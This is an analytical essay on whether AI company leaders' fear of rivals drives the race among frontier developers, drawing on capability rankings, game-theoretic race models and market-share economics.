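# Fear of rivals among AI company leaders and its part in the AI race

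## The companies, the people and how a motive can be tested

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. A handful lead the field and compete for customers, researchers, computing power and the top places in the rankings. Several of their chief executives also warn that AI could do catastrophic harm. *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, *Fortune*, 2026) described the result as a race that AI's leaders fear and are trying to win.

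People who study the industry use "race dynamics" to describe AI developers speeding up, or cutting safety work, because others do or because they expect others to. One explanation is that the people in charge fear being overtaken. Other explanations are market pressure, a sense of mission, ambition and money. All of them fit the broad facts, so choosing between them requires being clear about who the leaders are, what they decide and what would count as evidence of a motive.

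### Five leaders and their companies

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He, Elon Musk and others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. The chief executives of two of its main competitors, xAI and Anthropic, helped build OpenAI. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. xAI is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX, and also goes by the name SpaceXAI. Dario Amodei was a senior researcher at OpenAI before leaving to start Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. Amodei said in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had seven cofounders.

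The other two leaders are Demis Hassabis and Mark Zuckerberg. Hassabis cofounded DeepMind in London in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014 and still heads it as Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. Zuckerberg founded Facebook, now Meta, and expanded it from social media into AI.

These five do not have the same power over what their companies do. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta. Hassabis answers to Google's management, which sets the budget. OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023 and rehired him within the week. *'All Together Now' in AI*, by the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), calls this episode "the Blip". Anthropic now has public shareholders. A leader's motives can explain only the decisions the leader has the power to make, so Hassabis's motives in particular leave many of his company's decisions unexplained.

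The leading AI companies' models are close in capability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines scores on a range of tasks into a single index of model capability. Until June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above 50 on it. By mid-July six companies did, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026): Anthropic at 60, OpenAI at 59, the Chinese company Moonshot AI at 57, SpaceXAI at 54, and Meta and the Chinese company Z AI at 51 each. Anthropic had held first place since June 9, but its lead had since shrunk from four points to one.

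The order kept shifting in the autumn. In September Artificial Analysis had Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 53, with Meta's best model at 48. In late October, on a rebuilt index, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic at 58, OpenAI at 57 and Google at 50. Three weeks later Google had a model at 61, still third behind the other two. It was Google's fourth release in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The firm changed the tests between July and October, so a company's scores from different months do not show how much it improved. The gaps between companies in the same reading are more useful, but they are measured in points, which do not convert neatly into months, and they cover only models that the firm was able to test.

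Still, a one-point lead is small when there are four launches in eight days. Anyone running one of these companies should expect a rival to overtake it soon. That makes motive harder to determine, because a calm executive and a frightened one would make the same forecast.

### What the leaders decide

"Racing" is a loose word for a set of separate decisions, and a leader can hurry on one while holding back on another.

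One choice is when to train. Large models begin with pretraining, a long and expensive run in which the model learns from a mass of data. A company can start that run as soon as it has the chips, or wait. Another choice is how long to test. Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a set of published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before the company continues training or releases it. The company writes these rules and can change them. A third choice is when to release the model, which competitors and customers see at once. The last is how much to spend on computing power, and how much of the budget to put into safety research rather than capability. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei gave an example of spending on safety research. Anthropic paid for a team to study the inner workings of models for about four years in which, by Amodei's account, the work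 had no commercial value.

Now that AI does part of the work of building AI, a company must also decide whether to use a new model in its own research immediately or wait. Anthropic recently put off a pretraining run by at least six weeks and adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) reported his group's modelling of both. The training delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continued in the meantime, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. The 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the coming period of rapid progress, delayed the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These estimates are very uncertain,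 but they are a reason not to infer a company's motives from its most visible decision, since the six-week delay sounds like the bigger sacrifice but slows progress much less in this model.

### Three kinds of cause

Competitive fear is the expectation that a rival will get ahead, together with dread of what follows. The definition includes dread because a person can expect to lose without minding much. A leader may dread what happens to the company, which could lose its customers and its best researchers, or to the world, if someone careless or malicious ends up in control of a very powerful technology. The rival can also be a state. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he worries that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

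Attraction covers the rewards that draw a leader to build the technology, such as a mission, glory or wealth. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. A person with that history might want to build AI quickly even if no rival existed.

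Structural incentives are rewards and penalties that the market, investors or rivals' behaviour would create for anyone in the same post. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) describes such incentives in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, where a few lightly regulated companies race to win market share and investors' cash. A chief executive's wish to be rich is an attraction, but the company's need to raise billions for chips is a structural incentive, because it would weigh just as heavily on a successor with no interest in personal wealth.

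One act, such as Anthropic's decision to train models at the front of the field, can easily have all three causes. In his two essays, Amodei describes a mission (curing disease) and a fear (authoritarian states), and acknowledges that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom". He also holds that a careful and successful company pulls its rivals toward better safety practice, which he calls a "race to the top", and that the pull is stronger from first place. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads this as an admission that Anthropic races to superintelligence in order to also race to the top. Someone who wanted only to win, or only to keep the company solvent, would make the same decision to train.

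Asking what share of a decision each motive accounts for does not help much. If a leader needed both fear and investor pressure in order to act, removing either one would have prevented the act, so either could be credited with the whole decision. If each would have been enough on its own, removing the fear would have changed nothing, even if the leader felt it every day. Showing that a leader was afraid therefore does not establish that fear affected what the leader did.

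### Evidence about motives, from stronger to weaker

Private messages from the time of a decision are the best evidence of what a leader was thinking, because the writer does not yet know how things will turn out and is not addressing the public. The best-known examples are the emails that OpenAI's founders exchanged. But a private message may still be written to persuade its reader. A founder who warns a wealthy backer about a competitor may be frightened, or may be using alarm to raise money. When such messages come out through a lawsuit, the parties have also chosen which ones to present.

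Sworn testimony comes next, because lying under oath is a crime and opposing lawyers can press a witness harder than an interviewer can. But testimony usually comes years after the event, from people who have prepared with lawyers and have a stake in the verdict, and it covers only what they were asked.

Behaviour that requires a sacrifice is hard to fake, but it is much better evidence of what a company did than of why. In November 2026, ABC News reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls to slow down (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). The calls may have been insincere, but it is equally possible that Amodei believes it is pointless for one company to slow down alone, or that AI tools have sped up everyone's work. It can also be hard to tell whether a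 company has made a sacrifice. Anthropic's training delay looks like one, yet its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). One morning's share price is weak evidence of motive, but it does show that investors don't always punish a company for slowing down.

Public statements rank lower because they are aimed at customers, regulators, recruits and investors all at once. AP reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026) that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for possible stock market debuts, and critics had dismissed earlier warnings as a way to stir up excitement about AI. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf grants that Amodei may well be sincere but points out that his concern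 did not extend to delaying the share sale. Statements are most useful when they contain a promise with a date, because outsiders can then compare the promise with what the company does. Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz judges from the record that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes does not.

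Recollections are the weakest evidence of motive, because the speaker knows how events turned out and has had years to find a flattering version. Examples include Amodei's 2026 account of why he helped found Anthropic and the accounts Altman and Musk now give of OpenAI's early days. Accounts by former employees who have turned against the companies have the same weakness. Umoh observes that the longer people take part in something they later call dangerous, the harder it becomes to tell principled dissent from an attempt at absolution.

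### Three tests of what drives the race

If fear drives the race, then without it the companies would have trained later, tested longer, released later or spent less. Nobody can observe what less fearful executives would have done, but three questions can provide indirect evidence, because their answers should differ depending on which of the three kinds of cause was at work.

| Cause | Does behaviour change when a rival moves? | Would another leader have acted differently? | Does the race ease when the threat does? |
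|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive fear | Yes | Yes, if less fearful or more trusting | Yes, once the leader believes it |
| Attraction | Not much | Yes, if drawn to other things | No |
| Structural incentives | Yes | No | Only if the rewards and penalties change |

The pattern is rough. For example, glory often means being first, so a leader who craves it will watch rivals as closely as one who fears them.

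A rival's move is the easiest event to observe, but it is hard to tell whether a company reacted to it or acted at the same time by coincidence. The July launches came within days of one another, and some companies may have hurried theirs out in response, or all of them may have planned for July. Similar policies are also hard to interpret. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's, which may show that rivals copied it, but the essay *Two Anthropics* raises the possibility that large laboratories under similar regulatory pressure arrived at similar rules independently. A convincing case needs evidence that a company had a plan before its rival moved and changed it afterwards. Even a clear reaction does not show whether the motive was fear or structural incentives, since both would lead a company to react.

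Asking whether another leader would have made the same choice helps separate a leader's motives from the company's circumstances. If any competent replacement would have done the same, the leader's private fear is irrelevant. But researchers cannot replace a chief executive to find out, and OpenAI's brief change of leadership in 2023 ended before anyone could observe what a successor would do with the company. Researchers usually compare different companies instead, and Amodei has called the years since Anthropic's founding "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of doing things. Such comparisons are loose because leaders may act differently for financial reasons. Google can pay for AI out of its advertising business, and Musk's AI company is part of a rocket maker.

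Answering the last question requires a case in which a rival becomes less threatening, because it stumbles, promises to slow down or comes under a binding rule. Leaders who race out of fear should slow down if they believe a rival's promise to do so. Leaders who answer to investors may believe the promise and still keep racing until a rule binds everyone. The slowdown proposals of 2026 are the closest test so far, but a leader who keeps racing after a rival's promise may not believe it, so continued racing would also be consistent with fear.

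### Four views

Four accounts of the race combine these causes in different ways. The structural view is that the situation would make almost anyone race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as companies that cannot risk slowing down alone. A more personal view is that particular leaders' fear and distrust of one another started the race and keep it going. In a third account, some leaders say they race because a careful company at the front makes AI safer for everyone. The most sceptical view is that the race is an excuse for what the companies want to do anyway, and that they make it real by invoking it.

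## The view that the situation would make anyone race

The structural view holds that if every frontier developer got a new head, the race would go on, because the newcomers would face the same investors, customers and rivals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a version of this argument in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Russell believes each chief executive of a main AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do it alone, because competitors would take the company's place and investors would throw the executive out. According to NDTV, some of them had said so in public and some had told him privately. When several leaders called for restraint in September, Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* explained how the industry's competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely.

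On this view, urging leaders to be braver or more trusting is useless, and only changing the rewards and penalties would help.

Russell's report is weak evidence for the view, because executives who say that the system traps them are also excusing themselves. Nor do they all face the same threat of dismissal by investors, since Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. The argument is stronger when it is based on the need for money and customers, because even a leader with a secure job needs both.

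### Safety as a collective action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield developed this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while all three were at OpenAI. They describe AI safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Cooperating here means keeping up an acceptable level of work on safety, security and social effects, which companies can do while still competing on everything else.

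When one company cuts back on testing to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others cut back too. The companies end up roughly where they would have been if nobody had cut back, but with more dangerous products. In the extreme case, even the winner barely benefits from coming first.

Drug companies also gain from getting to market early, but they do not usually compete by cutting safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and buyers make drug companies bear much of the cost of unsafe products. Those pressures are weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge a model's safety, companies and regulators struggle to measure it, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. This explanation is untested, but it is structural because it does not require drug executives to be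 any less ambitious or fearful than AI executives.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks, carried out in three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. The experts gave "competitive dynamics", meaning a race among developers or states that makes unsafe releases more likely, a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. They estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments carried on as before. With pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, they put the chance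 at 7%.

That drop is one of the largest in the study, and it suggests that the experts thought outside measures could restrain the race without changing the people in charge. But Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk with a high starting figure has further to fall. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one, and those who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their colleagues. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular choices. More importantly for the question of motive, the experts estimated how much harm a race would do, not why companies race. Saeri and colleagues offer their own explanation in their discussion. They call the risks collective action problems because a developer that slows down bears the losses while society at large gets the benefit.

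### When trust matters and when it doesn't

Game theory offers a precise, checkable form of the claim that anyone would race. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 4, in arbitrary units. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each cell below shows the company's own payoff first and its rival's second.

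| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Company races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between two AI companies, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If its rival slows down, a company gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing down. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by both slowing down.

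Racing is the better choice here whatever a leader believes the rival will do. Let p be the chance that the rival slows down. The average payoff is 4p for slowing down and 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, for racing. Racing is better by 2 − p, which is never less than 1, so even a leader who was certain that the rival would slow down would do better by racing. The players don't have to be selfish, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the payoffs can stand for any goals, so two leaders with different and entirely public-spirited aims could both end up with less of what they wanted.

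Now change one number, so that racing alone pays 3 instead of 5.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Company races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A company should still race if its rival does, but it should slow down if its rival slows down. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. If p is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing is still worth 4p, and racing is now worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is better when p is above 2/3. Two leaders with identical companies, investors and rivals could therefore choose differently. A leader who puts the chance at 60% expects 2.4 from slowing and 2.6 from racing, and races. A leader who puts it at 70% expects 2.8 from slowing and 2.7 from racing, and slows down.

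So a strict structural view holds only if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, whether leaders race depends on what they believe about one another, not just on the situation.

Writers disagree about which game the companies are in. Axios described it as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a philosophy paper on the race to artificial general intelligence, presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and rejects it, arguing that racing adds to several risks, that people may overestimate its benefits, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. If that last point is right, p depends partly on what the leader does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries, cites work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young that treats the race between states as a trust dilemma, because a race raises the risk of war between great powers and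 of losing control of AI.

That argument is about states, but the company leaders' own warnings support a similar one about companies. If the danger of a catastrophe takes 2 from each company's payoff in the earlier prisoner's dilemma whenever at least one of them races, the game changes. A company then gets 3 for racing alone, 0 if both race, −2 for slowing alone and 4 if both slow, which makes it an assurance game, again with a threshold of 2/3. A leader who believed the warnings and counted the harm as a personal loss could therefore be in an assurance game, while a leader in the same job who discounted them would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

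Greater danger doesn't always make firms more cautious, though. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose capabilities can run ahead of a slowly rising safety threshold. Firms that are tied both pause while they are not too far above the threshold, but both race once they are well above it. In this model, each further step past the threshold adds no more risk than the step before. This may partly explain the racing, since a firm already far past the threshold has less to lose by continuing. Pausing becomes easier to sustain if the firms count any of the losses to society as their own.

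Real companies also interact repeatedly. Askell and colleagues note that this helps, because a company can reward a rival's restraint and retaliate against its cheating, and that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may have payoffs more like those of a stag hunt. If AI development is very fast, however, there may be too few rounds left for that to work.

### "Fear" and "greed" as payoffs

Game theorists have their own use of the word "fear", and it is easy to confuse with the emotion. Coombs (1973), in *A reparameterization of the prisoner's dilemma game*, treated the dilemma as a conflict inside one person, between a risk and an inducement to accept it, which can sometimes be read as fear and greed. Later work turned both into subtractions. In the version that Valencia-Romero and Grogan (2024), in *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*, use, fear is the payoff when both sides race minus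 the payoff for slowing alone. It measures how much a company loses by being the only one to hold back. Greed is the payoff for racing alone minus the payoff when both slow, so it measures the gain from taking advantage of a rival's restraint. (They then divide both by the range of payoffs, to compare games on different scales.)

With the numbers above, fear is 2 in both games. Greed is +1 in the prisoner's dilemma and −1 in the assurance game. In the assurance game, the trust a leader needs before slowing down is fear/(fear − greed), which is 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3.

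If the payoff for slowing alone were 1 instead of 0, perhaps because customers stayed loyal to a cautious company, fear would fall to 1 and the threshold in the assurance game would drop from 2/3 to 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing would remain the better choice. Even if the payoff were 2, which would remove fear completely, greed would still make racing better whenever there was any chance that the rival would slow down.

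The fear payoff doesn't measure what anyone feels. Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016), who simulated cooperation among organisations in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, say explicitly that they use the terms for differences between payoffs, not for any mental or emotional process. An executive's fear payoff can therefore be large or small regardless of how afraid the executive is. In most cases the payoff is a structural incentive, but feelings can affect it if a leader dreads a particular rival's victory enough to rate slowing alone as worse than the accounts would suggest. Coombs partly allowed for this by assuming that a hostile opponent increases the risk but doesn't change the inducement.

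### A race with enmity in it

The tables allow only two choices, but real companies can cut safety work by a little or a lot. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this by letting each team pick any safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

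A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of e above 1, which would describe teams that preferred a disaster to a rival's safe success.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leading team is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the runner-up has to make up that gap by taking fewer precautions, so its safety level must fall just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. Winning like that is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up. Losing is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI turns out safe with probability s and the runner-up values that result at 1 − e. Overtaking therefore pays if

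s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

As long as the leader's safety level is above Δ/e, the runner-up has a reason to undercut it, and the leader then has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead. The leader stops cutting at Δ/e, or keeps total safety if Δ is at least as large as e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. At that point the runner-up's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it overtakes or loses, so it has nothing to gain from cutting safety further. Doubling enmity to 1 lowers the safety level to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster to 80%, and halving the lead instead would have the same effect. Under this model, the narrow gaps between today's frontier developers look worrying, though nobody knows how to convert points on a capability index into the lead,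 Δ.

Safety also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, each one weighs the slightly better chance of winning that comes from cutting safety against the risk of winning with a more dangerous system. With n teams, enmity e between them, and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and μ, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or total safety if that exceeds 1. More teams therefore means less safety. The figures below use the paper's formulas with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, so the most capable team possible has twice the capability it would give up by choosing total safety.

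| Whose capability each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% |
| Its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity brings the figure for five teams with full information down from 67% to 45%.

Surprisingly, more information about teams' strengths tends to increase the danger. When teams know only their own strength, weak teams take risks and strong ones don't need to, so a disaster usually happens only if every team is weak. When all strengths are public, a close second is enough to push even a very strong leader into taking risks. But public information can be safer than private information where enmity is low and capability counts for little. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own strength and capability counts for a lot, because a weak team is then less likely to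 win.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the ignorant case, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Since then, public rankings and frequent releases have moved the industry some way towards full information.

### A race without any psychology

The teams in Armstrong's model calculate their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses an evolutionary model, in which players follow fixed habits instead. They meet in pairs, and those who do badly tend to copy those who do well.

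Each pair runs a race of many rounds. A safe player pays a cost in every round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe player avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed, s (a different s from Armstrong's safety level). The players share each round's income according to speed, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. Unsafe players risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned, and the chance of this is r for a player who is unsafe in every round. Others may also catch an unsafe player in any round, and the player then earns nothing from that round.

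When the race is short, the prize is much larger than all other payoffs. Two players get half the prize each whether both are safe or both are unsafe, but unsafe players get there s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − r. Safety is therefore better for the players as a group if 1 > s(1 − r), or equivalently r > 1 − 1/s.

Safe habits need much more than that to spread. An unsafe player takes the whole prize from a safe one and half of it from another unsafe one, for a total of 3/2 across the two kinds of opponent. A safe player gets half the prize from another safe player and nothing from an unsafe one, for a total of 1/2. Safety spreads only if 3s(1 − r) < 1, so r has to be above 1 − 1/(3s).

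If cutting corners makes a company 1.5 times as fast, unsafe development spreads when the risk of a setback is below 33%, and the players are better off for it. Above 78%, the danger keeps them careful. Between these thresholds, they would all be better off developing safely, but they drift into unsafe development anyway. Adding players who start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move, the classic remedy for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, does not change the thresholds. With more than two racers, the middle range grows and the range in which danger keeps players careful disappears, because it takes only one reckless player to win.

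This is the best theoretical support for the structural view, since nobody in the model fears or distrusts anybody. Copying success is enough to produce a race that the participants would prefer to avoid. However, the average payoff covers only the racers and leaves out the public. A society with more at stake than the companies would want safety at lower levels of risk than would be best for the companies.

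The result also depends on how close the finish is. In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the final prize, and safe habits usually win. Han and colleagues find cases in which players are more cautious than is good for them as a group. The AI industry looks like a long race because companies already earn money from each new model. But a leader who expects superintelligence within a couple of years will see a short race with an enormous prize. In 2019, Askell and colleagues considered a definite finish line speculative, but argued that a race with no end could still put pressure on safety if being ahead was worth enough.

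### How much the models leave to the leaders

The claim that anyone would race is weakest when it comes to enmity, which is how much a team minds another team winning. In Armstrong's model, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leading team's safety, even with the same technology and the same lead. Replacing all the company leaders would therefore leave the race unchanged only if the new ones minded losing to one another as much as the old ones did.

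Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but when the size of the lead is known, the leading team's level of precaution depends only on the runner-up's enmity. If the teams differed, a leading company run by someone with no hostility would still have to cut its precautions if the runner-up were very hostile. The other executives' attitudes are therefore part of each chief executive's situation, so replacing one executive might change very little even if replacing all of them would change a great deal.

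Enmity in the model also includes financial stakes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added a contract under which the winner gives away a fixed share of any enormous profits. Suppose enmity is 1, the winner gives away half, and the companies regard those donations as 40% as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, the companies then behave as if their enmity were 0.625. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level rises from 0.2 to 0.32, although the companies like and trust each other no more than before. High enmity has the same effect in the model whether it exists because a chief executive detests a rival or because the loser would go bankrupt.

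None of the models is fitted to company data. Nobody has estimated the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic, or how much faster a developer can move by skipping tests. Han and colleagues turned to theory partly because there was "no easy access to data" on the race. The percentages above therefore show how the pressures interact and are not forecasts. Other researchers have since measured some of the market's actual rewards and penalties. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a race game.

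Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage to moving first, though they acknowledge research in which latecomers often do better. They also treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They do not believe this, but they want to examine a bad case, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

The models show that a race can start and continue without unusually fearful or greedy people. But they assume that leaders are interchangeable by giving every player the same attitudes or the same small set of habits to choose from, so they cannot show that the people make no difference. Finding out whether they do requires evidence about real companies.

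## What it costs a company to fall behind

An executive who worries about being overtaken is right to worry if customers leave as soon as a rival releases a better model, and any successor would have the same reason to worry. If customers mostly stay, the worry must have another source. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how quickly customers leave and got very different results for a single model and for the company that makes it.

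### How fast a model loses its customers

Their data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from nearly every major developer. Its customers are mostly software makers who build AI into their products, and they can switch models by changing one line of text. They pay by the token, a short chunk of text that a model reads or writes. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model handles, and Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the weekly figures for February 2024 to October 2026, largely from archived web pages. They multiplied tokens by list prices to get each model's revenue, and combined test results from Artificial Analysis into a single scale of capability.

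One study followed 62 frontier models on the OpenRouter marketplace, defining them as models in the top tenth for capability when they went on sale. It measured changes in their share of the marketplace's revenue from four weeks after release, to allow for a launch period. Twelve weeks after that point, the typical frontier model had lost half its share, and after a year it had lost 96%. The rate of decline depended on the type of work. In programming, which makes up half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies, the share halved in nine weeks. In role-play it took about seven months to halve, and in translation it didn't fall at all.

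A trained model works as well a year after its release as it did on the first day, so the decline is probably due to better alternatives. To identify them, Zhang and colleagues tracked models at least 26 weeks old whose prices hadn't changed. They assumed that buyers' liking for these models was steady, so any loss of share meant that the alternatives had improved, and they could see which ones gained. Newer models from rival companies accounted for about four fifths of the share a frontier model lost in its first year. The company's own newer models accounted for between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily buyers stay with one developer, and price cuts on older models accounted for almost none.

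The four-fifths figure is less certain than the speed of the decline. It comes from 28 models that were still on sale after a year, and it drops to about half when measured against models at least a year old. The researchers also couldn't check it by comparing weeks with and without a rival launch, because few weeks pass without the launch of a comparable model.

### What a lead is worth

To explain the losses, Zhang and colleagues estimated a demand model. In it, each AI model has a weight that rises with its capability and falls with its price, and its share of sales is its weight divided by the total weight of everything on offer. Raising capability by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely models on the market differ, multiplies a model's weight by about 15. The capability of the best available model rises by about one standard deviation every year.

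This sensitivity to capability predicts how fast an unchanged model will lose share. Across twelve kinds of use, from programming to trivia, the predicted speeds matched the actual ones on average, though not in translation. This is good evidence that buyers are switching to other models because they are more capable, not just because they are newer.

The same arithmetic shows what a lead is worth to a company. Zhang and colleagues take three equal companies with 27% of the market each, and leave 19% for everything else, which they treat as open-weight models, the kind anyone can download and run. If one company moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead, its weight rises by a factor of e^(2.74 × 0.3), or about 2.28, where 2.74 is the estimated sensitivity to capability. Its share becomes

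27 × 2.28 / (27 × 2.28 + 73) ≈ 46%.

If the company falls behind by 0.3 standard deviations, about three and a half months of progress at the frontier's usual pace, its weight is divided by 2.28 and its share drops to 14%. The sensitivity is uncertain, but even at 2.0, two standard errors below the estimate, the company's share would be 40% if it pulled ahead by that amount and 17% if it fell behind.

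So a company gains 19 points by getting ahead, which game theorists call the "greed" payoff, and loses 13 by falling behind, the "fear" payoff. Economists call a contest like this a preemption game, because a company gains more by moving ahead first than by keeping level. On revenue alone, this is a prisoner's dilemma, though the risk of a catastrophe could still turn it into an assurance game. Executives who explain the race by the danger of being overtaken are right that the danger is real, but they leave out the gain from getting ahead, which is the larger incentive.

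A company would also lose market share much faster by stopping alone than by stopping together with its rivals. By the study's formula, a company with 27% of the market that stopped improving its models would at first lose about 4% of its remaining share every week. If all three companies stopped and only the open-weight models kept improving, each would lose about 1% of its remaining share a week. A company that paused for only six weeks, releasing nothing new while the rest of the market advanced, would drop from 27% to about 21% once buyers had fully adjusted. But only about half of any shift happens in the first five and a half weeks, so the company might avoid much of that loss if its new model then arrived on time.

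### Taking turns at the front

Companies improve their products in steps, and Zhang and colleagues built a second model to study when they release them. In it, two identical companies each decide every month whether to release an AI model as good as current research allows or keep its aging one. A release has a fixed cost, which covers testing, safety work and setting up the service. Each company chooses the timing that earns it the most, given what the other does.

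The two companies take turns overtaking each other, each releasing at least a month after the other. The table shows how the pace of releases depends on their cost, with the cost of each release given as a percentage of the market's annual revenue. "Colluding" companies maximise their joint profit, and a "planner" maximises that profit plus the benefit to customers.

| Cost of a release | Releases per company per year | Changes of lead per year | Releases if colluding | Releases under a planner |
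|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.6% | 4 | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 3 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 4 |

At costs between 1% and 3%, the model has no stable outcome of this kind, because each company's best timing keeps changing in response to the other's. At the lowest costs, the companies release four to six times a year, about as often as the leading developers do in reality.

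As in Han and colleagues' model, the companies race even without fear, but they release only slightly more often than would be best for them jointly. When a release costs 0.6%, they release four times a year instead of three. The cost of a release has a much bigger effect on how often they release. Since safety work is part of that cost, a rule that made thorough testing expensive for both companies would slow them down in this model without changing how they feel about each other.

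The planner's column seems to suggest that the race is too slow. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that companies invest too little, because customers gain more from better models than rivals lose. But their calculation leaves out accidents, misuse and loss of control. In their main estimate, a further improvement in capability is worth 17% more to society than to the company. If the expected harm from that improvement exceeded 17% of its value to the company, the conclusion would reverse.

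Actual release dates provide a rough test of whether companies take turns. Where the data were complete, Zhang and colleagues counted 30 frontier releases, eight of them from Anthropic. The median Anthropic release came one week after the latest rival release. Rivals made the other 22 releases over about 116 weeks, or one every 5.3 weeks. If Anthropic had released at random times, the median gap would have been about 3.7 weeks (5.3 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2).

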